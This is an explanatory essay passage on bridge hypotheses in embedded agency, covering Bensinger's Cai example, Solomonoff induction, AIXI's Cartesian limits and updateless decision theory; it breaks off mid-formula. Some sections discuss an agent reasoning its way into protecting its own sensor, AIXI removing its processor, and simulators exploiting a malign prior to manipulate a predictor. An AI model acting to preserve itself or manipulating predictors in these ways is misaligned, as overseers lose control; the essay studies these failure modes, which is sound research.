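# Bridge hypotheses: how an AI agent links its sensory experience to the physical world

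## What a bridge hypothesis is

A bridge hypothesis is an agent's uncertain, revisable belief about which states of the physical world correspond to which of its own percepts. A percept is any item of data on which the agent updates its beliefs, in whatever internal format it uses. It might be an array of numbers for a robot with a camera, or a patch of blue for a person. A physical hypothesis describes the world's states and laws in terms of atoms, fields or the tiles of a grid, and a list of atoms and their positions doesn't include a patch of blue. To test a physical hypothesis against its percepts, the agent needs a further belief that connects the two, and that belief can also be wrong.

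Rob Bensinger introduced the term "bridge hypothesis" in December 2013 in *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The problem came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had explained his thoughts on Facebook and answered questions there for several hours. Bensinger then turned the material into posts, so that open problems could be published using as little of Yudkowsky's time as possible.

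The post is the first of five on naturalized induction, the open problem of defining ideal learning for an agent that is a physical part of the world it learns about. In *Naturalized Induction*, Bensinger (2020) describes the task as building a predictor that treats itself, its data and its hypotheses as reducible to the physical things it posits.

### Learning from percepts

An agent that learns starts with a set of hypotheses and a prior, which is an assignment of probabilities to those hypotheses before any data come in. When data D arrive, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each hypothesis h:

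$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(D)}$$

Data D make a hypothesis h more or less probable depending on P(D|h), the probability of the data under the hypothesis. If h describes atoms and D is a patch of blue, P(D|h) has no value until a bridge hypothesis connects the two. *Algorithmic probability* (Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi, 2007) says that P(D|h) is often straightforward to compute and treats the prior P(h) as the conceptually hard part, but bridge hypotheses address a difficulty with P(D|h).

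The need for a bridge hypothesis is easy to overlook because textbook examples already connect the agent's input to its environment. *Bridge Collapse* (Bensinger, 2014) describes a program, Alice, that exchanges bits with an environment, Everett. Alice assigns 25% probability to each of four hypotheses: Everett always outputs 0, always outputs 1, copies Alice's last bit, or inverts it. After Alice outputs 1 and receives 1, the first and last hypotheses drop to zero and the other two rise to 50% each. Everett's output bits appear directly on Alice's input tape, so Alice needs no hypothesis about how a received 1 relates to Everett.

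Four hypotheses make a short list. Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 to use every program there is. In Solomonoff induction the data so far form a binary string x, and its weight is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here U is a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program), and ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits. The sum runs over the programs whose output begins with x, counting each program only up to the point where it has output x. The simplicity prior halves a program's contribution for each extra bit, so a 10-bit program contributes 1/1024 and an 11-bit program 1/2048. To predict the next bit, the method divides the weight of the longer string by the weight of the string so far, so the probability of a 1 after x is M(x1)/M(x).

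If a computable probability distribution μ generates the data, the expected squared errors of M's predictions, added up over the whole infinite sequence, come to at most K(μ)·(ln 2)/2, where K(μ) is roughly the length of the shortest program for μ. However, no computer can calculate M, because no general method can tell which programs will ever produce the required output. No computable method can match M's guarantee either. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short version of an argument for this that goes back to Hilary Putnam. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing as the next bit one to which the predictor gives a probability of one half or less. The sequence is computable, but the predictor's predictions for it never become accurate.

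Sterkenburg is also skeptical that this theory vindicates Occam's razor. The choice of U is arbitrary, and two choices can give the same string probabilities that differ by any factor. On this analysis, the predictions are provably good because the mixture dominates every computable distribution, giving each some positive share of the weight. It is unclear what the preference for short programs adds. This doubt is relevant to any plan to choose an agent's bridge rules by their simplicity.

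For an agent, x is a string of percepts. A program that reproduces x may contain a simulated universe and code that reads percepts from it, but it need not. The formula does not distinguish between these two parts, while Bensinger's main example separates them.

### Cai's two hypotheses

Cai is an imaginary agent whose percepts each have four quadrants, and each quadrant is cyan (C), magenta (M) or yellow (Y). Cai has had four percepts so far, CYYM, CYYY, CYCM and CYYY, and has to predict the fifth.

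Cai begins by believing that its world is a cellular automaton, a grid whose tiles change state under fixed local laws. ("Believing" is shorthand. Cai assigns probabilities and picks actions as though it believed this.) The grid is three tiles by three, with nothing beyond the edge. Each tile is white, black or gray, and Cai is the black tile in the middle. Tiles do not affect each other diagonally, so only the four tiles that share a side with Cai can directly affect its senses, and it must infer the corner tiles. Cai conjectures that the four quadrants correspond to the south, west, north and east tiles, in that order.

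Under Hypothesis A the colour code is plain: black tiles look cyan, white tiles yellow, gray tiles magenta. The laws are fussier.

- Adjacent gray and white tiles swap shades, except that a white tile with a white tile on one side and a gray tile on the opposite side turns black.
- A black tile between two white tiles turns white, unless it touches a third white tile, in which case it stays black.

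Under Hypothesis B, the only law is that adjacent gray and white tiles swap shades. The complication is in the colour code, which is the same as before except that a gray tile to the north looks cyan, as if it were black.

A swap is ambiguous where one gray tile touches two white ones. If we take it to mean that both white tiles turn gray and the gray one turns white, the rules reproduce all four percepts and the present state of the world that Bensinger describes for each hypothesis. In the table, the rows of each grid run from north to south, and W, B and G stand for white, black and gray.

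| Moment | Percept | Grid under A | Grid under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CYYM | WWW / WBG / BBB | WWW / WBG / BBB |
| 2 | CYYY | WWG / WBW / BBB | WWG / WBW / BBB |
| 3 | CYCM | WBW / WBG / BBB | WGW / WBG / BBB |
| 4 (present) | CYYY | WWG / WBW / BBB | GWG / WBW / BBB |
| 5 under A | CYCM | WBW / WBG / BBB | |
| 5 under B | CMCM | | WGW / GBG / BBB |

At moment 1 the two worlds are the same. The one gray tile lies east of Cai, and the only white tile it touches is the northeast corner. The two tiles swap, the gray moves out of Cai's sight, and the eastern quadrant goes from magenta to yellow.

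The hypotheses differ at the next step. The gray corner now touches two white tiles, the northern and the eastern. Under B, both turn gray. The eastern one looks magenta, as gray tiles do, but the northern one looks cyan because of the special clause in the colour code. Under A, the northern tile has white on its left and gray on its right, so it turns black and therefore looks cyan. (Cai also has white tiles to its west and east, and would turn white under A's second law if the white tile to the north did not trigger the exception.) The cyan is thus due to the tile's physical colour under A, and to how Cai perceives the tile under B.

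From moment 3 to moment 4 under A, the black northern tile has two white corners and the black Cai as its neighbours, and it turns white again. The gray returns to the northeast corner, which restores the grid of moment 2. Under B, the two gray tiles turn both upper corners gray. Each of Cai's four neighbours now has the same shade under both hypotheses, and the worlds differ only in a corner that Cai cannot see.

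The fifth percept depends on that hidden corner. Under A, the world repeats itself and Cai should expect CYCM. Under B, the two gray corners touch the western, northern and eastern tiles, so all three turn gray and Cai should expect CMCM. After that, the percepts under each hypothesis alternate forever between CYYY and that hypothesis's fifth percept, so the two predictions for the western quadrant differ at every second step.

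One more percept would therefore distinguish between them. Until then, both hypotheses give probability 1 to everything Cai has seen, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative odds unchanged from the prior. Cai's forecast depends on whether its prior penalizes complicated laws more than complicated bridges, and the definition of a bridge hypothesis doesn't specify how to weigh the two.

### The type error

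*Building Phenomenological Bridges* describes the underlying difficulty as a type error, the programming term for trying to combine incompatible kinds of values, such as a number and a word. Cai's hypotheses are about tiles and its data are about colours, so "gray" neither agrees nor disagrees with "magenta" until a rule relates them.

Bensinger argues that Cai would need a bridge hypothesis even if it called the tiles yellow, cyan and magenta instead of white, black and gray. It would have to match the magenta it perceives with the magenta it supposes to be out there. Hypothesis B would still be possible, as the claim that a magenta tile to the north looks cyan.

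A harder case is an AI that can decode its visual field into bits and inspect its own transistors under a microscope, where it finds that they have two states, positive and negative voltage. This closes nearly all of the gap between its experience and the physical world, but the AI still has to work out whether positive voltage corresponds to an introspected 1 or an introspected 0. Even if its percepts had the same form as the basic constituents of physics, it could never be certain that those constituents were basic, so it would have to keep considering hypotheses about smaller ones.

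This is a good argument that some mapping from world to data must exist whenever an agent tests a theory of the world. It is less clear whether the mapping must be a separate, explicit part of the agent's beliefs, and one commenter under the post denied that it must.

### Why a belief and not an axiom

A bridge rule states which physical states go with which percepts, such as "Gray tiles look magenta." It is a bridge hypothesis if the agent treats it as one possibility among others, with a probability that evidence can change. A rule that the designers build in so that no evidence can change it is a bridge axiom. Alice, for example, has the axiom that an environmental 0 is perceived as a 0 and an environmental 1 as a 1.

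Bensinger objects to giving the AI its bridge hypothesis as an axiom, although this would spare the designers the whole problem. The designers are not infinitely confident in, say, quantum field theory, or in their account of how the machine's perceptual states arise from it. An axiom would make the machine more certain than they are without giving it any more knowledge. The objection is even stronger for an AI whose hardware will change, since a rule that was true of the old camera may be false of the new one.

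Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis with a prior of zero keeps a probability of zero whatever happens. Suppose Cai had Hypothesis A's plain colour code as an axiom, and the next percept were CMCM. This would rule out Hypothesis A, and Cai could not switch to Hypothesis B because the axiom would have given it a prior of zero. Cai would have to keep inventing laws of nature to explain what is really a fault in its northern sensor, and further data would give it more to explain without correcting the error.

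Bensinger grants that an agent needs a prior to work at all. But an agent can recover from a mistake in a lopsided prior, and it can't recover from a mistaken axiom. How much harm follows depends on the mistake. Bensinger concludes that an AI without revisable bridges will either be unable to reason or will "reason its way off a cliff", but this argument alone doesn't support so strong a conclusion. A fixed device with well-understood wiring might run on a bridge axiom for years without trouble. The argument matters for an agent that is supposed to learn what it is made of, or to survive having its parts replaced.

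### Turning the bridge inward

Cai's colour code links percepts to things outside Cai, but bridge hypotheses can also cover an agent's percepts of itself, because a percept is anything the agent updates on. Bensinger gives the example of an AI that can sense how much memory (RAM) it is using. This reading is introspective, but it is also evidence that the universe contains a copy of this AI with at least that much RAM. Similarly, a person who longs to have children could infer from the longing alone that they may be the product of evolution. Introspection is fallible, as eyesight is, but a reading from either is evidence if it correlates with the state of the world.

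A bridge hypothesis can also run from the agent to the world, linking a decision, as the agent experiences it, to the movement that follows or to the outcome the agent expects from that movement. The link can be causal, or it can be an identity, where having a certain sensation is the same thing as being in a certain physical state.

The most important bridge for naturalized induction connects an agent's percepts to the hardware that produces them. Cai pictures itself as a single black tile, which could not carry out Cai's reasoning. Either the reasoning happens outside the world Cai pictures, or that world is much more complex than Cai supposes. People were once similarly ignorant of the hardware behind their own perception. Aristotle thought the brain cooled the blood, and it took dissection and microscopes before anyone could conclude that the brain is the organ we perceive with.

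*Bridge Collapse* describes a better-informed Cai, made of many tiles, with a sensor on its left side and a motor on its right. Its bridge hypotheses link its percepts to the left side and its decisions to the right. If this Cai wants as many gray tiles in the world as possible, it can work out that damage to its left side would give it worse information to act on, which would lead to fewer gray tiles. It can therefore conclude that it should protect its sensor, without being programmed to fear losing it.

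In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) credit Bensinger with this picture and divide it into three parts: what the agent knows of itself by introspection, its theories of the universe, and a "bridging hypothesis" that connects the two. They add that each hypothesis about the universe then describes the world as if from outside, what the philosopher Thomas Nagel called a "view from nowhere".

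### Bridge laws in philosophy

Yudkowsky's phrase in the Facebook discussion, "bridging laws", is easy to confuse with the bridge laws that a different Nagel, Ernest, made famous in the philosophy of science. Ernest Nagel wrote about reducing one theory to another, as when physicists derive the laws of heat from the mechanics of molecules. The laws of heat include the term "temperature" and the mechanics of molecules does not, so the derivation needs extra premises that link the two vocabularies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* records that Nagel allowed these links to be connections of meaning, conventions, or testable factual claims.

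Evidence can overturn a factual bridge law of this kind, as it can a bridge hypothesis. But the law connects two public theories and is the same for everyone who uses it, whereas Cai's bridge hypothesis connects a theory to one agent's private data. It includes Cai's position on the grid and the order of Cai's quadrants, so an agent on another tile would need a different one.

Carl Hempel's "bridge principles" come closer. According to *Theories in Science*, a set of teaching notes at Michigan Technological University, Hempel used them to connect a theory's underlying entities to phenomena that people already know, for example charged particles to voltage and current, and he held that without them a theory could not be tested or used to explain anything. Bensinger wants bridge rules for nearly the same reason. But Hempel's familiar phenomena are still shared between people, and may come from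 earlier theories.

The word "phenomenological" also suggests a comparison with psychophysical laws. David Chalmers argues that physical processes alone do not explain why there is any conscious experience (the "hard problem" of consciousness), and that experience is a fundamental property of the world. In *Mind and consciousness*, Chalmers (2009) argues that progress then depends on principles much like the fundamental laws of physics, which would correlate brain measurements with people's first-person reports. Such laws would specify which physical systems have which experiences, and would hold everywhere, whether or not anyone believed them.

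A system can use a bridge hypothesis even if it has no experiences. Bensinger uses "phenomenology" to mean an agent's models of its own introspected states, and he says in a footnote that he does not assume an artificial scientist would be "particularly conscious". Even if Cai were a bookkeeping routine that assigns probabilities to encoded images of colour fields, it would face the same type error and need the same colour code.

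Bensinger still saw a connection with the hard problem. He suggested in the comments that minds notice the problem because they represent their own subprocesses in different formats, and he hoped the framework might help theorists such as Chalmers describe how experience relates to computation in the brain. One reader thought this was a distraction because Chalmers would be unlikely to accept an account of formats as an account of experience. The reader was probably right about Chalmers, but the case for bridge hypotheses does not depend on persuading him, because a dualist who builds a robot still has to connect its camera readings to its physics.

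## Whether a simplicity prior can choose the bridge rules

An agent can weigh complicated laws against complicated bridges by writing both out in bits and applying a simplicity prior. In *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, Bensinger warns that this can go wrong in two opposite directions.

If the prior penalizes complex bridges too lightly, the agent can keep its physics trivial and put all the complexity in the bridge. Bensinger's example is a universe consisting of a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each atom to some complex experience. If the penalty is too heavy, the agent will settle on the simplest bridge, which says that it experiences whatever exists, and it will then need a world full of objects shaped like its own mental states.

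In their crudest form, both hypotheses just store the percepts. Each of Cai's percepts is one of 81 possible patterns, so a record of them grows by about 6.3 bits per percept, whether the hypothesis puts it in the world or in the bridge. If the prior penalizes every bit equally in both places, a law that generates the percepts must eventually have a higher prior probability than the record, because the law doesn't grow.

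A subtler way to copy Cai's percepts is to suppose that the world is a screen that shows CYYM once and then alternates between CYYY and CYCM. This hypothesis is harder to dismiss because it has a law, makes the same predictions as Hypothesis A, and may well take fewer bits to describe than A's grid of tiles. Tiles shorten the description only when the agent has richer data, with many percepts that share hidden causes.

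### The price of a bridge bit

Suppose Hypothesis A needs 40 bits of physics and 10 bits of bridge, while Hypothesis B needs 25 bits of physics and 20 of bridge. (These numbers are invented.) Under a simplicity prior, B's lead of 5 bits puts it ahead by 32 to 1. Now charge double for every bridge bit:

| Charge per bridge bit | Total for A | Total for B | Prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 45 | B leads 32 to 1 |
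| 1.5 | 55 | 55 | Even |
| 2 | 60 | 65 | A leads 32 to 1 |

Cai's best guess about the laws of nature therefore changes with the penalty on bridge complexity, and a general preference for simplicity doesn't determine how large that penalty should be. The bit counts also depend on the choice of universal machine. A programming language with a short word for "northern gray" would shorten the description of B's bridge by several bits.

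In this case the fifth percept will end the disagreement by eliminating A or B, whatever the prior odds. Noise would slow this down only a little. If each hypothesis allowed a 1% chance of the percept that the other predicts, the fifth percept would shift the odds by a factor of 99, enough to turn odds of 32 to 1 for a hypothesis into odds of about 3 to 1 against it.

Sterkenburg proves the general result behind this for a mixture of predictors scored by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to what happened. The mixture's total loss never exceeds that of any predictor in it by more than minus the logarithm of that predictor's starting weight. If B is true, a mixture that gives it a starting weight of 2⁻⁴⁵ therefore loses at most 45 bits more than it would have by using B from the start. Doubling the bridge charge raises the limit to 65 bits. A badly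 chosen charge therefore does limited damage to prediction, though the limit doesn't measure the harm to an agent that acts on a wrong prediction.

Evidence can't decide between two bridges that predict the same percepts. If we exchange gray and white in every grid of Hypothesis B, its only law, that adjacent gray and white tiles swap shades, stays the same. The colour code changes so that gray tiles look yellow and white tiles look magenta, except that a white tile to the north looks cyan. This version is as long as the original and always predicts the same percepts, so the odds between the two stay even.

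Cai can ignore the difference if it only wants to predict its percepts. But if it wants as many gray tiles as possible, it should aim for magenta if the original is right and yellow if the exchanged version is right. Neither further observation nor simplicity can determine which is right.

### A bridge inside the program

One commenter under *Building Phenomenological Bridges* argued that Solomonoff induction already handles bridges without anyone having to add them. Suppose a program can compute the state of the universe at each time t, and call that state S(t). The program can then contain a function f that finds the machine running the agent within that state and returns the machine's input:

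$$x_t = f(S(t))$$

Here S is the physical hypothesis and f is the bridge. Apart from a little code to join them, the length of the program is the length of S plus the length of f, so an extra bit lowers the prior probability by the same factor whether it is in S or f. In the invented example, Solomonoff induction would favor B by 32 to 1.

This f is also a belief and not an axiom. Another program in the mixture can pair the same physics with a different f, and the percepts raise or lower the weight of each pair. If someone turns the camera upside down, programs with the right new f will come to hold most of the weight. The commenter seems to be right that Solomonoff induction can learn bridges of this kind without anyone labeling them as bridges.

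Bensinger's answer concerns what happens after f is applied. The program prints a bit, and the agent perceives it. This last step is the same in every program, and no evidence can revise it. It is the bridge axiom of Alice, the program in *Bridge Collapse* that exchanges bits with its environment, Everett.

Everett can influence Alice only by writing on her input tape. An AI that thought it was like Alice would believe that its environment can't edit its source code, force it to halt, or affect it in any way it wouldn't immediately detect. Bensinger points out that a volcano doesn't harm a machine by sending it unhelpful bits. A more realistic Everett could read Alice's output and then do anything, including damaging her work tape or destroying her. Making Alice a part of Everett would be more realistic still.

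So f can describe many ways for data to reach the agent, including through broken cameras and distorting lenses, but it can't describe a change in the thing that receives the data. How much this matters depends on what the agent does with its predictions.

### AIXI and the anvil

Bensinger's test case is AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter defined by joining Solomonoff induction to the pursuit of reward. No computer can run it, but it remains an important standard: *From AGI to ASI* (2026) presents it as the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence. At each step AIXI takes an action a and receives a percept e, which includes a reward r. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give the general rule for an optimal agent of this kind, which chooses the next action as

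$$\arg\max_{a_{t+1}} \sum_{e_{t+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m}) \sum_{i=t+1}^{m} r_i$$

Here m is the last step that the agent plans for. For AIXI, ξ is a mixture of all programs that take in actions and print percepts, with shorter programs weighted more heavily. Two features of the formula make AIXI a Cartesian agent, one that can only represent itself as joined to the world by fixed channels. The actions enter each program from outside, so no program has to include the process that produces them. The formula also assumes, at every later "max", that AIXI will still exist and choose actions as well as it does now.

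Bensinger imagines building AIXI on an impossibly powerful computer and rewarding it for scientific exploration. AIXI drops an anvil on itself as an experiment. He argues that it does this because it compares the percepts it might receive after the impact and never considers that it might receive none.

The natural fix is to add programs that halt. Bensinger replies that the shortest program to fit the data will never contain an instruction to halt, because the instruction takes extra bits and the agent has no past experience of halting to justify them. His comparison of program lengths is correct but limited. If "halt when the anvil lands" takes ten bits, the prior favors the same program without that clause by 1,024 to 1, and nothing AIXI sees before the impact can change those odds.

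This argument is not enough to support the conclusion. AIXI maximizes expected reward, so even a one in a thousand chance of losing all future reward is a reason not to drop the anvil, unless AIXI expects some reward for dropping it. Halting also probably does not always need its own clause. Suppose f means "find the machine and return its input." Once the anvil flattens the machine in the program's physics, the search finds nothing and the program may stop printing. A program that kept printing percepts would then need the extra instruction.

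The commenter who proposed f saw that it might not work this way. If the input sits in a row of capacitors, f might instead mean "the electric fields at these points," and those fields still have values after the capacitors are destroyed or moved. AIXI would then expect its percepts to continue, as readings of an empty patch of space. Both versions of f fit the data perfectly before the impact, so the choice between them depends on the prior. This is a better argument for Bensinger's conclusion than the extra length of a halt instruction, but the outcome depends on which version of f is shorter, and nobody has shown which is.

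The formalism also allows for endings. Wyeth and Hutter note that the probabilities of continued histories often add up to less than one, because an interaction may stop at a finite time. In Solomonoff's sum, a program that prints x and then nothing more adds to the weight of x but not to the weight of x0 or x1. We can read the missing share as the chance that the data end after x. Designers often rescale the probabilities to add up to one, which removes that chance.

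If they leave the gap in place, it contributes nothing to expected reward, so the end of the interaction counts as a reward of zero. AIXI will avoid that end if rewards are positive and seek it if they are negative. Another commenter illustrated how misleading our intuitions are with an example where reward is −0.999 and its absence is −1. An AIXI that never considers its end would act the same on this scale as on the usual one, but we would picture a tortured being that longs for death instead of a hedonist that protects itself.

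Another fix is to represent destruction as a "null" input, such as a permanently black screen. Bensinger replies that a program that switches to null will always be more complex than one that makes the same predictions up to that point and then prints garbage. As stated, this looks wrong, because an endless run of zeros has a very short description, while a particular string of random bits takes about as many bits to specify as it contains.

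His argument is stronger if the comparison is with a program that carries on as before, since that program needs no switch. But AIXI could learn about switches by covering its camera, unplugging a sensor for a while, or watching an anvil land on another robot whose camera feeds AIXI's screen. It could then predict a black screen with the lowest possible reward as it predicts anything else, and that prediction would deter it as effectively as a concept of death.

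### Irreversible harm and a parasite in the machine

Under Bensinger's *Bridge Collapse*, the commenter V_V objected that the anvil story conflates two problems. The first is learning by trial and error when some mistakes are permanent. This problem is well known in reinforcement learning, and V_V noted that the first AIXI papers mention it and then assume it away. V_V doubted that it has any general solution, because a learner that doesn't yet know what an anvil does needs either a suitable prior or a supervisor. The second is making decisions when actions may modify the agent, which V_V thought was easier for computable variants of AIXI, since they can represent themselves as part of the environment.

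V_V added that an ordinary agent can evaluate "this destroys me" as "this leaves the world in a state where I can never gain reward again." Bensinger agreed, but replied that reasoning about one's own physical nature includes anything useful about the physical conditions for one's computations, not just when one will die. In *The Problem with AIXI*, a later dialogue on the LessWrong Wiki, he also conceded that people have some trouble predicting the results of self-modifications they have never tried.

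The exchange makes the anvil look like a poor example, since a human toddler could make the same mistake. A commenter under *Building Phenomenological Bridges* described a failure more peculiar to AIXI. Suppose AIXI studies the computer it runs on. It will find the circuits that carry its actions to the motors and learn to protect them. But its model inserts each possible action from outside, so the processor that computes those actions appears to do nothing except draw power and risk a short circuit. AIXI would therefore have reason to carefully remove the processor.

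Whether AIXI would protect its processor depends on where its best programs insert the actions. It will if they insert them at the processor, because damage there would then block the actions, but it won't if they insert them at the wires to the motors. While the machine works normally, both kinds of program predict the same percepts. Removing the processor would distinguish between them, but AIXI couldn't learn from the result because it would no longer be running.

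### What recent work on AIXI has proved

Wyeth and AIXI's inventor, Hutter, accept the objection that AIXI is a Cartesian dualist. They compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without believing that the game is simulating the player. Their theorems are about "joint AIXI," a variant that treats its actions and percepts as one sequence and tries to explain both by the same rules. The theorems do not cover anvils or self-surgery. Researchers had usually assumed that joint AIXI's direct approach would fail, but nobody had proved it.

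In a simple test environment, each percept is a copy of the last action. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's mixture assigns to the whole run of correct percepts shrinks to zero as the run grows. Ordinary AIXI's mixture assigns the same run at least some fixed positive probability, however long it gets. But the proof lets an adversary choose the actions, and joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence.

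They also prove that if we rescale the mixture's probabilities to add up to one, the variant eventually predicts any deterministic environment correctly, even when an adversary chooses the actions. They doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance. The result also has a drawback, because rescaling removes the shortfall in probability that could represent the agent's end.

The difficulty arises because AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so it can't appear in its own hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if the environment may contain another AIXI, the true environment lies outside the class that AIXI considers, and theorems that assume it lies inside no longer apply.

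Wyeth and Hutter think highly of an existing remedy, reflective AIXI, which enlarges the hypothesis class with machines that can consult a special "reflective oracle." This removes the mismatch by making the agent no harder to compute than the environments it considers. The agent still needs unlimited computing power, though, and they say it is unclear how it would treat improvements to itself. The recent work confirms that AIXI is Cartesian and that this invalidates some of its guarantees, but not that AIXI would destroy itself.

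### When simulators offer a shorter bridge

The number of bits needed to specify a bridge also matters in an argument that Solomonoff's prior is "malign," meaning that it gives too much weight to hypotheses under which someone is manipulating the agent. To predict an agent's percepts from ordinary physics, a program must pick out one machine among everything in the universe and specify how to read its input, which could take a great many bits.

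Suppose a program computes another universe with simple laws, in which intelligent beings evolve. These beings work out that agents somewhere are making important decisions with a simplicity prior, and decide to influence those agents. They simulate such an agent's surroundings and write its percepts wherever a short program would most easily find them. The program no longer needs a long description of the agent's peculiar location, because the simulators chose that location as worth influencing. If this saves 30 bits overall, the simulators' hypothesis starts out about a billion times as probable as the true one. It can match every percept the agent has received so far and then make false predictions when the simulators choose.

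We don't know whether the supposedly shorter program is actually shorter, because nobody can calculate the length of either one. But the argument does show that counting physics bits and bridge bits equally isn't a neutral choice.

One proposal in the debate over this argument is to use a different prior for each part of a hypothesis. The physics gets a simplicity prior, which favours short programs even if they take a huge amount of computation to run. The prior for the bridge instead favours rules that are quick to compute, even if they are long to write. In the sketch, the prior draws a program for the physics in Solomonoff's way, then draws a number n from a distribution that often gives very large values. It builds a random finite automaton (a machine with n internal states and no other memory) and passes the program's output through it. Since every hypothesis comes with a large bridge,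 simulators gain nothing by offering a short one.

One objection is that this brings back the apricot, because the physics could be a giant universe that runs every possible computation, with the bridge picking out the one that matches the data. But moving complexity from the physics to the bridge makes a hypothesis much less probable. If the bridge needs a particular arrangement of n states, the chance of finding it inside a random automaton with m states is roughly m⁻ⁿ. With 1,000 states and a required arrangement of 50, that chance is about 2⁻⁴⁹⁸, whereas 50 bits of program would have a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰.

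This answers the apricot objection, but the proposal is still a sketch. Its supporters hope to prove that two agents in the same universe with roughly the same information would reach similar conclusions. Critics worry that any remaining flaw in the prior would give simulators something else to exploit. Vanessa Kosoy discusses bridge rules and malign priors in the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). In infra-Bayesian physicalism, the agent infers which computations the physical world runs.

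### One bridge for every mind

People have also used simplicity to argue about consciousness. A LessWrong post of 30 November 2025, *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?*, reconstructs one such argument from a talk by cube_flipper. Computationalists hold that what a brain experiences depends only on its computations, so a perfect digital copy would have the same experiences. Their opponents in this debate, whom the post calls physicalists, identify experience with some fairly simple physical phenomenon, such as activity in the brain's electromagnetic field.

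The argument divides a model of the world into three parts: a complete physics, a bridge that gives the experience at any region of space and time, and a pointer to the region that is you. Cai's bridge hypothesis combines the last two. A physicalist bridge only has to pick out a pattern in a field, while a computationalist bridge has to do something similar and then interpret the pattern, perhaps through electrical components, logic gates, machine code and several programming languages. If both fit the data equally well, Solomonoff induction should favour the physicalist bridge because it is shorter.

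The post's author leans towards computationalism and hopes there is a short general rule for when a physical system carries out a computation, which would cover all the layers at once. Nobody has found such a rule, and the author admits that the complexity objection is hard to answer without one. Even a short rule might be no shorter than a bridge defined directly on the physics.

This argument assumes that all minds share one bridge, which doesn't follow from Solomonoff induction. A program that predicts your percepts needs to read only your region of the world. Another program could make the same predictions but contain a different rule for everyone else, and you could never tell the two apart from your percepts. Solomonoff induction would favor a shared rule if it made the whole program shorter, but it doesn't give a program more weight for being right about other people. The post acknowledges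 this and adds a separate premise that our theory of our own experience should also be our theory of everyone's.

Even if the physics settles what an agent perceives, a program that computes the physics needs extra instructions to find the agent's percepts in the result and print them, and these make the program longer. A commenter under *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* objected that the bridge shouldn't add to the program's length if experience follows necessarily from physical law. That may be a good point about consciousness, but the program still needs those instructions to predict percepts.

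The post also considers an experiment that alters a brain's electromagnetic field but leaves its computations unchanged. Cube_flipper expects the experience to change, and the post's author expects it not to. If the subject reported no change, a physicalist could still say the subject was mistaken. A robot's bridge hypothesis is easier to test because its percepts are the data it updates on. If engineers move its program to a new kind of chip and the same data keep arriving, a rule that tied those data to the old chip is false.

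## Whether an agent can do without bridge hypotheses

Bensinger himself found bridge hypotheses awkward, and in January 2014 he wrote a short post called *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* Designers have to get the penalty on bridge complexity right, and a framework that suits one kind of brain may fail when the agent extends its visual system onto new hardware and has percepts that nobody planned for.

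There is also an objection of principle, because a lasting divide between sensations and the world sounds like dualism. It can be put as an argument:

1. The world is purely physical, and so is any agent in it.
2. Accurate beliefs look like the things they are about.
3. An agent that completely understood itself and the world would therefore have only physical beliefs, and would have no use for a bridge.

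Bensinger accepts the first premise but replies that a single universe does not require a single way of representing it, just as having one Earth to walk on does not make one leg best for walking. The sciences of the mind eroded the belief that mind and matter are separate substances, but people still have separate mental and physical concepts, which remain useful even when both refer to the same thing.

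This seems right. The objection works only if an "accurate" belief is one that resembles its object, but "accurate" can also mean true, as when a tide table is accurate without resembling the tide.

Part of the objection still holds, though. An agent that knew the complete physics of its camera, cable and processor could calculate which voltage a red lamp would produce without an extra law. But like the AI that examines its own transistors, it would still have to know which processor it runs on and which voltage it registers as a 1. It is an open question whether knowing these things requires a special kind of belief.

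### Removing the parts one at a time

Bensinger argues that an agent needs bridge hypotheses by considering what happens when parts of a learner are removed. Learning needs one process that produces updates and another that gets updated. Without the process that produces updates, Bensinger's example agent, Cai, has no sensory input, only world-models that never change. Without the process that gets updated, Cai sees colours forever but never considers what they might be colours of, and it has neither memory nor expectation. If Cai keeps both processes and loses only the bridge, it collects data and then discards it, because nothing connects the data to its beliefs.

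All three cases convincingly show that some link must exist, but not that it must be a separate hypothesis. Alice, the program that swaps bits with Everett, updates successfully with a fixed link. In Solomonoff induction, the function that reads percepts from a simulated universe is a link, though no one has labeled it as one. Two commenters under Bensinger's post described designs that still use their data without a separate bridge hypothesis. One imagined an agent that knows only about the world, so that each perception is a change in its world-model. The other had a formalism that does not divide universe from bridge and starts from an "innate model" of reality that already contains the bridging rules.

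A fixed link has the drawback of any bridge axiom, but an implicit link that evidence can change does not.

Bensinger allows that a single process might serve as both perception and expectation, but he doesn't know what it would look like. He says trying to combine them would be like trying to get an agent to smell colours. Perceptions and hypotheses have different functions, and an agent that reasons about its own thinking will make systematic errors if it confuses them. This is a sensible reason to design an agent that keeps the two separate, but it doesn't prove that every learner must do so.

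### Choosing a policy without updating

Bensinger knew of only one framework that might avoid the distinction, updateless decision theory (UDT). Jim Babcock, Vladimir Slepnev and Wei Dai, who invented the theory, had raised it with him, but he said he did not understand it well enough to judge.

Slepnev explained how he thought it worked in the comments under *Building Phenomenological Bridges*. The agent has a prior over world programs, each of which computes a whole universe. One of them might be a cellular automaton that contains a computer, which contains an operating system, which runs the agent. Nothing in the world program marks where the agent begins, and the agent need not know what a transistor is. It does know its own source code, including the inputs and outputs. (This is possible because a program can contain a full description of its own code, a trick called quining. The description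 leaves out the state of the machine's memory and circuits.)

The agent then looks for proofs of the form "if my program implements this map from inputs to outputs, then this world program behaves like so." If w is a world program with prior probability P(w), and w_π is its history when the agent's program implements policy π, the agent picks

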